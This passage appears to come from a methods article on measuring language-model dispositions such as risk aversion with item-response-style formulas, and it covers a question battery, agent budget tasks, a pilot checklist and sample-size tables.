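A test can also use questions with right answers, if agents with too much or too little of a disposition get them wrong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues developed a statistical model for such tests. In one of their questions, a researcher can choose $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The first option is clearly best, and only a strong taste for risk would lead an agent to choose the gamble.

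For each question, GPT-4.1 judged which dispositions would lead to the right answer, on a scale from −3 (extreme risk seeking) to +3 (extreme risk aversion). For this question, it chose the range from −1 to +3.

Let θ be the agent's disposition, and let l and u be the lower and upper ends of the band. With g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as in ordered beta regression, the probability of a right answer is

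A × g(c(θ − l)) × g(c(u − θ))

The first g is small when the agent has too little of the disposition, and the second is small when it has too much. The other two terms keep the curve's meaning the same for narrow and wide bands. If r is half the width of the band and a is a basic steepness, then

c = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/g(cr)²

With these choices, the probability of success is 1 in the middle of the band and about one half at its ends. For the funding question, with a = 1, an agent at +1 always succeeds, while an agent at −1 succeeds 54% of the time and an agent at −2 succeeds 17%. If u is infinite, the second g equals 1 and the formula becomes the standard model of ability, in which more ability always raises the chance of success.

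Software estimates θ by finding the value that makes the agent's right and wrong answers most probable. If an agent succeeds when the band starts at −2 but fails when it starts at −1, its θ is probably between −2 and −1.

The researchers tried this on ten LLMs from six open-weight families, plus GPT-4o and o1. They wrote about 350 questions for each of four dispositions: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and readiness to give opinions beyond one's knowledge. They used seven system prompts to instruct each model how strongly to lean one way or the other. GPT-4o's estimated risk aversion was −2.16 under the most risk-seeking prompt and 2.37 under the most cautious one. The correlation between intended and estimated levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 model-disposition pairs, but for introversion it was that high in only four of the 12 models.

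The method works less well when a model is told to be extreme or is given no instruction. When the researchers told o1 to be as reluctant as possible to speak beyond its knowledge, the estimate was −13.68 with a standard error of 393. The bands reach only to −3, so the questions probably couldn't show how far below −3 the model was. Without any instruction, GPT-4o and Nemotron gave answers about risk that the fitted curve explained no better than a constant success rate would. This is a more serious weakness than failing at an artificial extreme, because evaluators usually want to measure a model as users will meet it.

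The evidence that behaviour can be predicted on new tasks is also indirect. The slight improvement in predictions on unfamiliar question sets came from ratings of the questions, not from the model's estimated θ. The same is true of a test with 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, where adding a rating for readiness to speak beyond one's knowledge improved predictions by a similarly small amount. These results suggest that knowing which dispositions a question involves helps with prediction, but they don't show that a θ measured on one test predicts choices on another.

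### A battery of questions for 28 dispositions

Romero and colleagues built their battery on this model. It contains 8,376 multiple-choice questions, with 48 to 420 for each disposition. Every question has a sound option, an option that appeals to a biased agent, and one that is bad for some other reason. An LLM wrote each question to separate two neighbouring levels, such as +1 from +2.

Each band extends to one end of the scale, so a question can detect either too much of a disposition or too little, but not both. An evaluator needs both kinds of question to locate an agent. It would also make sense to treat the open end of each band as infinite. If the formula treats −3 as a real boundary, it gives an agent at −3 only about an even chance of succeeding on questions meant to catch the opposite bias, which that agent should find easy.

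The researchers have checked the questions but have not yet used them to measure any AI system. A second LLM judged each question's band without seeing the intended one. It matched both ends in 30.5% of cases and came within one level at both ends in 83.2%. Agreement was worst for questions whose bands stop at 0, where it matched only about 8%. These questions are supposed to separate a neutral agent from a mildly biased one, a distinction that matters for most ordinary models. For now, the battery is best treated as a set of candidate questions for a pilot.

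### The objection that tuned tasks misrepresent deployment

A deployed agent can empty the account. If the evaluator tunes the payoffs until no agent empties it, the test may measure a mild trade-off that the agent will rarely face and miss the behaviour that matters. In the neighbourhood simulation, for example, households moved regularly only after the researchers made them pick one action per period, a rule that real households don't face. Liu and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the simulations they tested.

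This objection is sound if the evaluator reports the interior choices as a forecast of deployment. It is better to use them to estimate a preference, and then to predict from that preference what the agent will do when extremes are attractive. Suppose the budget agent spends 67% in the task with declining usefulness, which implies a w of about 1.5. If purchases are instead equally useful, the agent should spend everything when a dollar spent costs $1.20 of reserve and nothing when it costs $1.80. The evaluator can run both versions. If the agent spends everything at $1.80, something other than the estimated preference is influencing its choice, perhaps a rule about using up budgets.

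*EconEvals* offers a little evidence that scores carry over to other settings. When results are averaged by company, models that favoured equal pay also gave answers that people judged to lean further towards the US Democratic Party. But the comparison covers only four companies, and political slant is very different from how an agent allocates work.

It is safest to run two tasks. A tuned task measures how strong the preference is, and an untuned copy of the deployed task measures how often the agent goes to the limit. The untuned copy should keep the deployed instructions, interface and range, even if nearly every run ends at 100.

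### A checklist for the pilot

- Write down the disposition, the formula that links it to the best choice, and the largest acceptable share of runs at a limit.
- Calculate the best choice for weak, moderate and strong versions of the disposition, and confirm that they differ by more than the agent's rounding.
- Check that the software carried out and recorded what the agent proposed.
- Tell the agent what to value, such as its own earnings alone, and see whether it finds the right amount. If it can't, its other choices won't reveal what it values.
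- Change the payoffs so that the best choice moves. An agent that still picks the middle of the range may be choosing it out of habit.
- Count the runs at each limit separately for every agent and condition. To avoid tuning the task to a hoped-for result, try conditions about as strong as the planned ones but with different wording.
- If runs still pile up, use the range-widening test to learn whether the cap is holding them back, then adjust one setting at a time.
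- Fix the task, the exclusion rules and the analysis, and keep the pilot runs out of the main results.

### How many runs to plan for

Suppose the evaluator accepts a task only if an agent chooses the limit in at most 10% of runs. If the agent never chooses the limit in n independent pilot runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on that share is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which falls below 10% at 29 runs. If it chooses the limit once, the evaluator needs 46 runs in total to get the bound below 10%.

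For the main runs, suppose two agents have latent means 10 points apart and a standard deviation of 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, an evaluator who could see every latent value would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 10²

or about 141 runs per agent. Censoring increases that number. The table gives the increase for a Tobit model in which each agent has its own mean and standard deviation, when both agents reach the limit about equally often.

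| Share of runs at the limit | Multiply by | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 144 |
| 37% | 1.22 | 173 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 214 |
| 63% | 2.2 | 313 |
| 80% | 5.8 | 817 |
| 90% | 17.8 | about 2,500 |

Having 10% of runs at the limit adds almost nothing to the number of runs needed, so there is little point in tuning a task until no run reaches it. Reducing the share from 80% to 10% saves more than 670 runs per agent, which should be far more than a pilot needs. The multipliers assume normally distributed latent values and independent runs of one wording. If the limit is a separate choice, only interior runs contribute to the interior average. Collecting 100 interior runs takes about 159 runs in total when 37% are at the limit and 1,000 when 90% are.
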